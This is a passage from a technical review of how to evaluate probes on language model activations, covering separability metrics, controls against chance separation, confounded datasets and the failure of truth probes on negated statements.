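*u*·max(0, *Wh* + *c*) + *b*

Each row of *W* is a linear probe, the maximum sets negative results to zero, and *u* combines the remaining values. With 100 rows and 4,096 dimensions, *W* has about 410,000 weights, 100 times as many as a single linear probe, so the network can more easily fit chance patterns in the training data.

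In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer compared the two kinds of probe on mentions of identity groups and related attributes, such as gender and dialect. They tested the probes on eight datasets, using averaged final-layer activations from many models. Their score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) against recall (the share of positive texts that are flagged). Over all the results, the linear probe was better by only 0.08 standard deviations.

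The main exception was Jigsaw, their largest dataset. In a second experiment, on models where the network had looked promising, a network trained on Jigsaw scored 0.116 higher than a linear probe on unseen Jigsaw texts. It also scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher on the other six datasets in that experiment, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Jigsaw's labels. Networks trained on SBIC, which has a tenth or less of Jigsaw's training texts, usually did worse than linear probes. Schröder and colleagues recommend starting with a linear probe, especially since most bias benchmarks are small.

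If a neural network probe clearly outperformed a linear probe on held-out texts, that would suggest that a single direction misses part of the concept. Description-length probing makes the comparison stricter by also counting the bits needed to transmit the labels using each probe.

### Accuracy, AUROC and *d*′

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged as the classification threshold changes. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold or on the proportion of examples that are positive.

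The discriminability index *d*′ (read "d-prime") measures the distance between the classes in standard deviations:

*d*′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the probe scores in each class. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) applies this formula to activations projected onto the difference of means. *d*′ was high in the nine datasets where steering worked best, and the classes overlapped in the nine where it worked worst.

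If the scores are normally distributed, *d*′ determines the AUROC. Take a random positive and a random negative, and subtract the second score from the first. The result is normal with mean μ₊ − μ₋ and variance σ₊² + σ₋². AUROC is the probability that this result is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊² + σ₋²)) = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For classes with equal variances, this gives:

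| *d*′ | AUROC | Best accuracy with balanced classes | Positives detected when 1% of negatives are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 95% |

The last column matters most for a monitor. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 misses almost two thirds of the positives if its users can tolerate false alarms on only 1 per cent of negatives. A benchmark for monitoring should therefore report the detection rate at a realistic false-alarm rate as well as the AUROC.

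Unlike AUROC, *d*′ still distinguishes between probes when their AUROCs are all close to 1. However, it can mislead when the scores are far from normal, because it uses only their means and variances. Both *d*′ and AUROC also miss differences in spread. If two normal classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, *d*′ is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, even though extreme scores nearly always belong to the wider class.

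In several dimensions, *d*′ can refer to different quantities. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) divides the distance between the class means by the standard deviation within a thin slice along the line joining them. This standard deviation is smaller than that of all the activations projected onto the line, so it gives a larger *d*′. In the two-dimensional example, the slice gives 2.11 and the projection gives 1.26. The larger value is the *d*′ of the best linear probe, Fisher's discriminant, and the smaller one is the *d*′ of the difference of means. A builder who scores texts by their position along the difference of means should report the smaller value.

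### A separability score for individual neurons

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) asked whether the latents of an SAE separate concepts better than the original activation dimensions do. They call both latents and dimensions "neurons". They compute their concept separability score for one neuron at a time by comparing the distributions of its values for *k* concepts.

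The comparison starts from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is. For a distribution with density *f*, it is *H*(*f*) = −∫ *f* log₂ *f*. Let *f*₁ to *f*ₖ be the neuron's densities for the *k* concepts, and let *M* be their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = *H*(*M*) − (*H*(*f*₁) + … + *H*(*f*ₖ))/*k*

This is the number of bits that one reading of the neuron provides, on average, about which concept a text shows, if all the concepts are equally common. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log₂ *k* if they do not overlap. Dividing by log₂ *k* and taking the square root gives a distance between 0 and 1:

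*D* = √(JSD / log₂ *k*)

The score of a layer is the average of *D* over all its neurons.

Suppose a neuron's values are uniform on [0, 2] for negatives and on [1, 3] for positives. Each density is ½, so each entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Their average *M* has density ¼ on [0, 1], ½ on [1, 2] and ¼ on [2, 3], and its entropy is

¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

The divergence is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. Since log₂ 2 = 1, the distance is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The 0.5 bits make sense because half of the readings fall outside the overlap and identify the class, while the other half provide no information.

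For the same neuron, a negative's activation can exceed a positive's only if both lie between 1 and 2. This is true of a quarter of the pairs, and the negative is higher in half of those, so the AUROC is 1 − ⅛ = 0.875. The formula for normal distributions would give 0.89, since *d*′ is 1.73.

The Jensen–Shannon distance and AUROC can differ greatly. If negatives fall between 1 and 2, and positives are equally likely to fall between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, the distance is 1, its maximum, while the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. This happens because the distance reflects any difference between the distributions, including differences that a single threshold cannot capture.

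### What the score shows for sparse autoencoders

Fereidouni and colleagues computed the score for Gemma-2-2B and several of its SAEs. On DBpedia, a collection of texts in 14 classes, the results were:

| Representation | Average number of active latents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.405 |
| SAE with about 16,000 latents | 116 | 0.621 |
| SAE with about 16,000 latents | 285 | 0.543 |
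| SAE with about 65,000 latents | 93 | 0.680 |
| SAE with about 65,000 latents | 197 | 0.644 |

The SAEs also scored higher than the base model on four other datasets and in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that SAEs separate concepts better, and that larger and sparser ones do so best. The scores in the table are square roots, which inflates small values, so they are easier to interpret when squared. A neuron with a score of 0.405 provides 16 per cent of the information needed to identify the class, and one with 0.680 provides 46 per cent.

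A special rule complicates this comparison by setting a neuron's distance to 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. A latent that is active for only one text in the whole dataset therefore gets a perfect score. If zeros counted as activations, a latent that is active for 1 per cent of the texts in one DBpedia class and for no others would have a distance of only 0.03, because its value is zero for nearly every text and a zero provides almost no information about the class. Even a latent that is active for every text in one class and for no others would score only 0.31, since a zero still leaves 13 possible classes.

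The paper's appendix describes a filter that would remove many of these latents. It excludes any latent that is active for fewer than 10 per cent of a concept's texts, on the grounds that intervening on such a latent is meaningless. But the paper applies this filter to its experiments on removing concepts from the model, and does not mention using it for the separability score.

The special rule could account for much of the SAEs' lead. If 36 per cent of the latents in the first SAE scored 1 under the rule and the others averaged 0.405, the same as the base model, the overall average would be 0.621. The SAE with the highest score would need a share of 46 per cent. The paper does not report the actual shares. Sparser SAEs have higher scores at both sizes, which fits this explanation as well as the one Fereidouni and colleagues give. Recomputing the scores with zeros included, or with the 10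 per cent filter, would help distinguish the two explanations.

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring latents that are never active. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes a different score for SAEs, based on the similarity of the inputs that activate a latent. It gives inactive latents a score of 0 and averages only the scores above zero. Whatever rule builders choose, they should report how many latents it affects.

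Some evidence suggests that the Jensen–Shannon score measures something useful. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed the activations associated with one concept and measured how much more accuracy fell for that concept than for the others. When they suppressed the activations only partially, this difference had a correlation of 0.77 with the score across all datasets and representations. However, the correlation combines base models and SAEs, so part of it may come from the general gap between the two groups.

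The score is also unsuitable for deciding whether a whole layer separates a concept. In the earlier example of a concept spread over 4,096 dimensions, each dimension has a Jensen–Shannon distance of only about 0.02, although a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99. Rotating the activations would also change the Jensen–Shannon score, but not how well Fisher's discriminant separates the concept.

### Measuring the geometry of whole classes

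Other scores measure how the two classes are arranged in activation space and don't require a probe. Some of them, like Ponde and colleagues' ratio, use distances or angles between texts and can miss a separable concept. In *Fresh in memory*, the average cosine similarity between data from the two training stages was usually higher than the similarity within the second stage, even though a linear probe could distinguish the stages.

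Manifold capacity measures linear separability more directly. It depends on *N*\*, the number of random dimensions that must remain for a flat boundary to separate the classes. Chun and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Multiply the activation of every negative by −1 and leave the positives unchanged.
2. Form the cone of all vectors that are sums of these activations with non-negative weights.
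3. Draw a random vector from a standard normal distribution, find the point of the cone nearest to it, and square that point's distance from the origin.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The average is *N*\*, and the capacity for two classes is 2/*N*\*.

If the classes are well separated, the activations from the first step point in roughly the same direction. The cone is narrow, a random vector usually has only a short projection onto it, and the capacity is high. If the classes are mixed, the cone is wide and the capacity is low. The calculation has no offset, so the boundary has to pass through the origin. A builder may therefore want to subtract the overall average activation first.

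The capacity also depends on the number of texts. With random labels and fewer texts than dimensions, *N*\* averages half the number of texts. The chance capacity is therefore about 0.016 for 256 texts and 0.004 for 1,000, so capacities are comparable only between datasets of the same size.

In Chun and colleagues' reasoning experiment with 256 expressions, described earlier, the capacity for a finished result fell almost to the chance level, while probes still recovered that result with over 90 per cent accuracy during the next two steps. The scores can diverge because a probe needs only one good direction among thousands, whereas the capacity is high only if random low-dimensional projections also preserve the separation.

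They also tested whether the capacity rises again later only because the model is about to write the earlier result. They told the model to write asterisks in place of the expression that would refer to that result, and the capacity still rose when the next step needed the result. This suggests that the rise is connected with the computation. They found the same pattern in other models and in a task about applicants' eligibility written in ordinary prose. Both tasks have a fixed sequence of steps, so it is uncertain whether the pattern extends to open-ended reasoning.

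Chun and colleagues consider it an advantage that the capacity requires no training and no train-test split. For a benchmark this is also a limitation, because the capacity describes only the sampled texts and cannot show whether a boundary works on new ones.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How many texts does the probe classify correctly at a given cut? | Accuracy | Depends on the cut and the share of positives |
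| Does the probe rank positives above negatives? | AUROC | Says little about very low false-alarm rates |
| How many positives would a monitor catch? | Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Needs many negatives to estimate |
| How far apart are the classes compared with their spread? | *d*′ along the probe's direction | Misleading if the scores are far from normal |
| Would new texts give the same direction? | Split-half agreement | A stable direction may represent a confound |
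| Does a single direction miss part of the concept? | Lead of a nonlinear probe over a linear one | Needs many training texts |
| Do single neurons or latents respond differently to different concepts? | Jensen–Shannon score | Depends on how rarely active latents count |
| Do the classes stay separable in a few random dimensions? | Manifold capacity | Depends on the number of texts; no test on new ones |

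## Ruling out separation by chance

When there are few texts and many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of activations. If someone labelled 1,400 texts by tossing a coin, a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions could normally still separate the two classes perfectly. Separating the training texts is therefore weak evidence for a concept. A benchmark needs controls that show how much separation the same procedure would produce if no concept distinguished the two groups.

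### Counting the separable labellings

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many two-class labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can separate. Three points in a plane have 2³ = 8 labellings, and a straight line can separate all eight unless the points lie on one line. The corners of a square have 16 labellings, of which a line can separate 14. The two exceptions put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

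For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

2 × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n* − 1. The points must be in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than *d* of them. Dividing by 2ⁿ, the total number of labellings, gives the share that a hyperplane can separate. This share equals the probability of getting at most *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

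With *d* + 1 points there are only *d* tosses, so the share is 1 and every labelling is separable. With 2(*d* + 1) points there are 2*d* + 1 tosses, and at most *d* heads is exactly as likely as more than *d*, so half of all labellings are separable. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the share falls from nearly everything to nearly nothing within a narrow range:

| Number of texts | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
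|---|---|
| 4,097 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,298 | 13% |
| 8,500 | 0.05% |

PoolBench has 1,400 training passages per concept, far below the first limit. The ambition dataset has about 8,298 training texts, so roughly one in eight random labellings would still be separable.

Real activations are not always in general position. Before the first layer, for example, all sentences that end in a full stop have the same last-token vector, so no boundary can separate them.

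### How often training sets are separable

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often classes are linearly separable in language model activations. They took last-token activations from 28 layers for six datasets of human-written texts. On each of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between the classes. They counted a combination as separable if the classifier made no errors on the training texts under at least one of three settings, and 152 combinations met this test. A simpler algorithm, the perceptron, separated 144.

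Because training did not always converge, Gao and colleagues treat the counts as a diagnostic and not as proof. The uncertainty is mostly in one direction, since a failed run may have missed a boundary that exists. They also measured accuracy on held-out texts for six models, using the layer that did best on validation texts:

| Dataset | Separable layers, out of 28 | Held-out accuracy, range over six models |
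|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 28 | 89.6–96.5% |
| Cities | 26 | 98.8–99.9% |
| STSA | 26 | 93.2–94.8% |
| HateXplain | 26 | 74.1–79.0% |
| Common | 24 | 71.6–74.6% |
| CounterFact | 22 | 80.0–90.9% |

Separability on the training texts predicts held-out accuracy poorly. Cities and HateXplain were separable in the same number of layers, but their held-out accuracies differ by at least 20 points. CounterFact was separable in the fewest layers, but its held-out accuracy was higher than that of HateXplain or Common.

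When a training set is separable, many hyperplanes fit it perfectly, but they can perform differently on new texts. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution, because scaling up a separating *w* and *b* always lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues therefore used validation texts to choose the strength of the penalty. For HateXplain in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this gave a held-out accuracy of 75.9 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for a fixed penalty.

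### Held-out texts and shuffled labels

A boundary that fits the training labels by chance should classify new texts no better than guessing. Better-than-chance accuracy on held-out texts therefore rules out memorisation, provided that the training set contains no texts closely related to them.

To test the effect of such related statements, Gao and colleagues repeated their CounterFact experiment with all statements about the same subject in the same set. Their logistic probe's average accuracy rose from about 84 to 86 per cent. The accuracy of xRFM, a version of the recursive feature machine, rose from about 82 to 86 per cent, which eliminated the logistic probe's lead of almost two points. A plausible reason is that the original split, like one that divides matched pairs, could put a true statement in the training set and a false one about the same subject in the test set.

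Shuffling the labels shows what scores chance can produce. The builder assigns the labels at random, repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and records the test score. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the share of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the real one estimates the probability of scoring at least that high by chance. In a dataset of matched pairs, the builder should swap labels only within pairs, so that each pair still has one positive. If the builder also shuffles the test labels, the shuffled scores will average above 0.5 when the layer is chosen on the test set, so this control can detect that error too.

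Abdelwahab and colleagues used a simpler version in the Toronto experiments. They randomised either the labels of the training and validation texts or the tokens fed to the model, then tested the probe on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in every layer of all seven models. They believe this shows that the probes did not learn the concepts by themselves.

The result does not support that conclusion. Random training labels contain no information about the real labels of the test texts, so any probe would score about 50 per cent in this test, however much it could memorise. The control does show that the test labels did not leak into training. A test of how much a probe can learn by itself needs meaningless labels assigned by the same rule in the training and test sets.

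### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on randomly assigned labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they picked a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word. If they picked a verb tag for "cat", they labelled "cat" with that tag in every training and test sentence. A probe can only solve this task by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

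They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the calculation is

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

The table compares this with three other probes:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
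| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger network raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The network's slight advantage on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network scored 92.3 per cent on the real labels and 93.0 per cent on the control labels.

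Limiting the probe to a few dimensions made it more selective and barely reduced tagging accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Tagging accuracy was 0.6 points lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily in the first layer, which helps with both tagging and the control task.

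A control task is supposed to measure only the probe, but its score also depends on how clearly the activations identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that uses a prompt instead of a classifier. The prompt scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gave it the lowest selectivity in the comparison, even though the paper's other tests indicated that it learned the least by itself. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

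*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words, without using context.

### Probes with fewer weights

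Abdelwahab and colleagues also reduced the number of dimensions. They computed principal components from the activations of their templates and kept the first 20, 40 or 80, so that the probe had only as many weights. The accuracies for ambition, using the last token, were:

| Model and layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
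| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 77% | 80% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 1 | 65% | 67% | 74% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 15 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 89% |

This is stronger evidence than the 50 per cent scores. In 80 dimensions, a probe can separate half of all possible labellings of 162 points. The training set has over 8,000 texts, so a probe of this size has very little capacity to memorise their labels. Its accuracy must come mostly from a pattern that many texts share.

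The smaller probes are still much less accurate in the middle layers. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the error rate rises from 9 to 20 per cent. Some of this loss probably occurs because the dimensions were chosen by how ordinary book sentences vary, and that variation may not involve ambition. In the first layer of Qwen, the 80-weight probe did better than the full one, which suggests that the full probe fitted some noise there. Abdelwahab and colleagues accept that part of the accuracy may still be due to the probe.

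Cover's count also explains the chance level of manifold capacity, the score that Chun and colleagues used. Half of all labellings are separable without an offset when there are twice as many texts as dimensions, so separating randomly labelled texts takes about half as many dimensions as there are texts.

### Description length

To limit a probe's size, the builder has to decide how small it should be. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid that decision by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A good probe shortens the message, but the total includes the bits needed to communicate the probe.

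In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. There is no trained probe for the first block, so each label takes log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. Because both sides train the probe themselves, the sender doesn't have to transmit the probe's weights.

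Suppose a benchmark has 1,400 texts in two classes. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 300 texts, their labels need 300 × 0.32 = 97 bits, and if it gives 0.95 for each of the last 1,000, those need 74 bits. The total is 271 bits, compared with 1,400 without a probe. If the probe could not predict another concept at all until it had seen 400 labels, the total would be 400 + 74 = 474 bits, although the final probe would be just as good.

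The alternative is a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the weights. A weight takes fewer bits if it can be sent with low precision, and training removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. With the probe, the results were:

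| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still had a much shorter code, because the probe could learn them from fewer examples. The variational code gave similar results, and across ten probe settings the code lengths were more stable than the accuracies.

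Description length and selectivity can still rank layers differently. The shortest description length for the real tags is at layer 1, but the difference between real and random tags is larger at layer 2, in both accuracy and bits. The description length for the real labels is more relevant to a separability benchmark because it measures how easily a probe can learn the concept from a given layer.

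### Untrained models

The controls so far vary the labels or the probe. Another control keeps both and replaces the model with a copy that has random weights. Chun and colleagues cite two earlier studies, Zhang and Bowman (2018) and Wieting and Kiela (2019), in which probes reached high accuracy on random features. Voita and Titov also note that accuracy is often not much higher for trained models than for random ones.

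A linear probe can score well on a random network because the network still gives different words different vectors. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.016 of zero. The average of a sentence's random word vectors therefore retains most of the information about which words occurred, and the probe can learn a weight for each frequent word.

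A probe on averaged token embeddings reaches 87 per cent accuracy on the ambition dataset, which suggests that a probe on an untrained model could also score high. Trained embeddings have an advantage, though, because they place words of similar meaning near each other, so a probe that has learned about "aim" can also use "strive". Running the benchmark on an untrained Llama-3-8B would show how much of the separation depends on training.

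Zhang and Bowman found that trained and untrained models differ more clearly when the probe has fewer training examples. Benchmark builders should therefore compare the models using several sizes of probe training set, or compare their description lengths.

### Random sets and the geometry of categories

Chance can also produce geometric patterns that look meaningful. Park and colleagues extended their work on pairs such as "king" and "queen" to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises their results. A feature like "is an animal" corresponds to a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members corresponds to a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the members' vectors. The polytope is usually a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. Park and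 colleagues also found that levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, so the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

Golechha and colleagues replied in 2025 that random sets of concepts with no shared meaning show the same structure. According to Ma and Wolfinger, Golechha's group found that both the orthogonality and the polytopes arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces.

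Any three points form a simplex (a triangle) unless they lie on a line, and any four form one (a tetrahedron) unless they lie in a plane. In thousands of dimensions, a handful of vectors will almost always form a simplex, whether they represent mammals or randomly chosen words.

The right angles need a short calculation. Suppose every word has a random vector whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let *a* be the average of a large set of *A* words, and *b* the average of some of those same words. In each coordinate, both the variance of *a* and its covariance with *b* are 1/*A*. The covariance of *a* with the step *b* − *a* is therefore

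1/*A* − 1/*A* = 0

On average, then, the difference between the subset's vector and the large set's vector is at right angles to the large set's vector, and in thousands of dimensions individual cases stay close to that average. This holds even if the words in the subset have nothing in common. Park and colleagues estimated their vectors with a more elaborate method than averaging, so the calculation illustrates the problem but does not reproduce their experiment.

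This reply removes one piece of evidence for hierarchical representations but doesn't show that models lack them. A pattern counts as evidence if it is stronger for real categories than for random sets of the same size. The probe error in Ma and Wolfinger's WordNet test met this criterion, with shuffled categories giving an error of about 0.5.

### Confounded datasets pass most controls

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. This holds only if nothing else predicts the labels. A control task tests whether the probe can learn arbitrary labels, but a probe can do well on a dataset with a simple confound without being able to do that.

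Take a benchmark whose positives are all longer than its negatives but otherwise no different. The table shows how each control would turn out for a probe that detects only length:

| Control | What it rules out | Result on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts | Memorised training texts | High score |
| Shuffled labels | Luck and leaks from the test set | Chance |
| Control task | A probe that can learn arbitrary labels | Low control score, so high selectivity |
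| Fewer weights | A fit that needs thousands of weights | High score if the remaining dimensions contain length |
| Description length | A pattern that is hard to learn | Short code |
| Random sets | Structure found in any set of vectors | Chance |
| Untrained model | Separation that does not depend on training | High score if the untrained activations also reveal length |

Only the untrained model is likely to expose the problem. The benchmark would pass all the other checks, and its description length result would look especially good because a rule based on length is so easy to learn. The Toronto datasets have the same limitation, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns beyond sentence structure may still reveal the label.

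A control task can include a confound that the builder already suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched (copied) into another run. Patching succeeds more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

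One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The real probes outperformed this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position.

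The builder of a concept benchmark could similarly shuffle labels among texts of the same length or from the same source. If the real probe scores no higher than one trained on the shuffled labels, length or source may explain its whole score. Each control tests only for the confound it was built for. A classifier given only surface features of the text, like the one that Namjoo and colleagues used on MedHallu, can help to find confounds that the builder did not suspect.

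## Testing the probe on other datasets

If a probe detects only a confound such as length, testing it on a random held-out split won't show the problem, because the training and test texts come from the same dataset and share the confound. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. To learn whether the classifier recognises the animal or the ground, researchers would have to test it on a photograph that breaks this pattern, such as one of a cow on sand.

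For texts, the builder needs a second dataset in which the suspected clue no longer goes with the label. The builder trains the probe once, keeps its direction and offset fixed, and scores texts that differ from the training texts in more and more ways:

| Test | What changes | Example with true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Subject and vocabulary | Train on cities, test on animals |
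| New sentence forms | Grammar | Insert "not", or join two statements with "and" |
| Another corpus | Authors, style and labelling method | Test on claims that another team collected |
| Another language | Nearly all the words | Test on German translations |
| Text the model wrote itself | The situation in which the text arises | Test on lies the model tells in a role play |

This order is only a rough guide to difficulty. In the experiments described here, inserting "not" did far more damage than translating into German.

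### Pairing statements with their opposites

True and false statements are a convenient test case because they can be labeled from facts on any topic, and a small change of grammar can reverse the label. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", writing one true and one false statement for each city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that the country name alone, such as "China", doesn't predict the label. They used other templates for translations of Spanish words and comparisons of two numbers.

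Several templates have a counterpart with the opposite truth value. The city and translation statements also appear with "not", and "larger than" also appears as "smaller than". For statements joined by "and", Marks and Tegmark made each part true independently with a probability of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time.

The negated statements help to distinguish truth from familiar wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", a language model considers "France" the most likely country, although it makes the statement false. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability reversed with negation:

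| Dataset | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish probable from improbable text, using texts without factual claims that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. It was accurate on the affirmative Spanish statements, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are less probable than false ones. A probe that is accurate on both kinds of dataset must therefore detect something besides probability.

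Whether one direction worked for both forms depended on the layer and the model. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false city statements separated in opposite directions for the two forms. By layer 12 the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they aligned. True and false number comparisons separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Training probes on both forms raised their average accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements correctly classified over 95 per cent of the affirmative Spanish statements.

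### The failure on negated statements

The pairing was a response to a dispute that Levinstein and Herrmann had started earlier in 2023. They rebuilt a truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network, for LLaMA 30B. They trained it on affirmative statements about six topics and tested it on a seventh, where it did well. Then they inserted negations into the test statements. These are the accuracies at the fourth-last layer:

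| Test topic | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, with some negated training statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

For the last column, they added the affirmative statements on the test topic and negated statements on the other topic to the training set. Accuracy remained poor, and they concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth only in the training data.

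The small number of negated statements may explain part of this result. When the test topic was scientific facts, the training set had 550 negated statements and about 16,000 affirmative ones. A feature that reverses with negation would have predicted about 97 per cent of the training labels correctly.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels to give a statement and its negation different outputs that add up to 1. The probe learned to detect negation, as its average output at the same layer was 0.990 for affirmative statements and 0.012 for negated ones. Its accuracy in telling true statements from false ones was only 56.8 per cent.

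They also object more generally that more varied data cannot completely solve the problem. Dataset builders can only use statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be easy to verify and widely accepted. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass most tests. Popular misconceptions can separate truth from common belief, since people believe them and builders can still label them as false. But each such test rules out only one other property the probe might be detecting, and no labelled dataset can contain truths that nobody knows.

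### A second direction that reverses with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that a general truth direction does exist, but that training on affirmative statements mixes it with another direction. They approximate a statement's activation as

activation = topic average + τ*t*_G + τ*p* *t*_P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

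The product τ*p* is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so in the city dataset *t*_P tracks whether the city is actually in the country named. This resembles the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark suggested.

A two-dimensional example shows how a probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Let *t*_G be (1, 0) and *t*_P be (0, 1), and ignore the topic average. True affirmative statements then average (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1), while true negated statements average (1, −1) and false ones (−1, 1). The difference of means for affirmative statements points along (1, 1). Along this direction, true and false affirmative statements have average scores of 2 and −2, but true and false negated statements both average 0, so the probe cannot separate the two negated groups.

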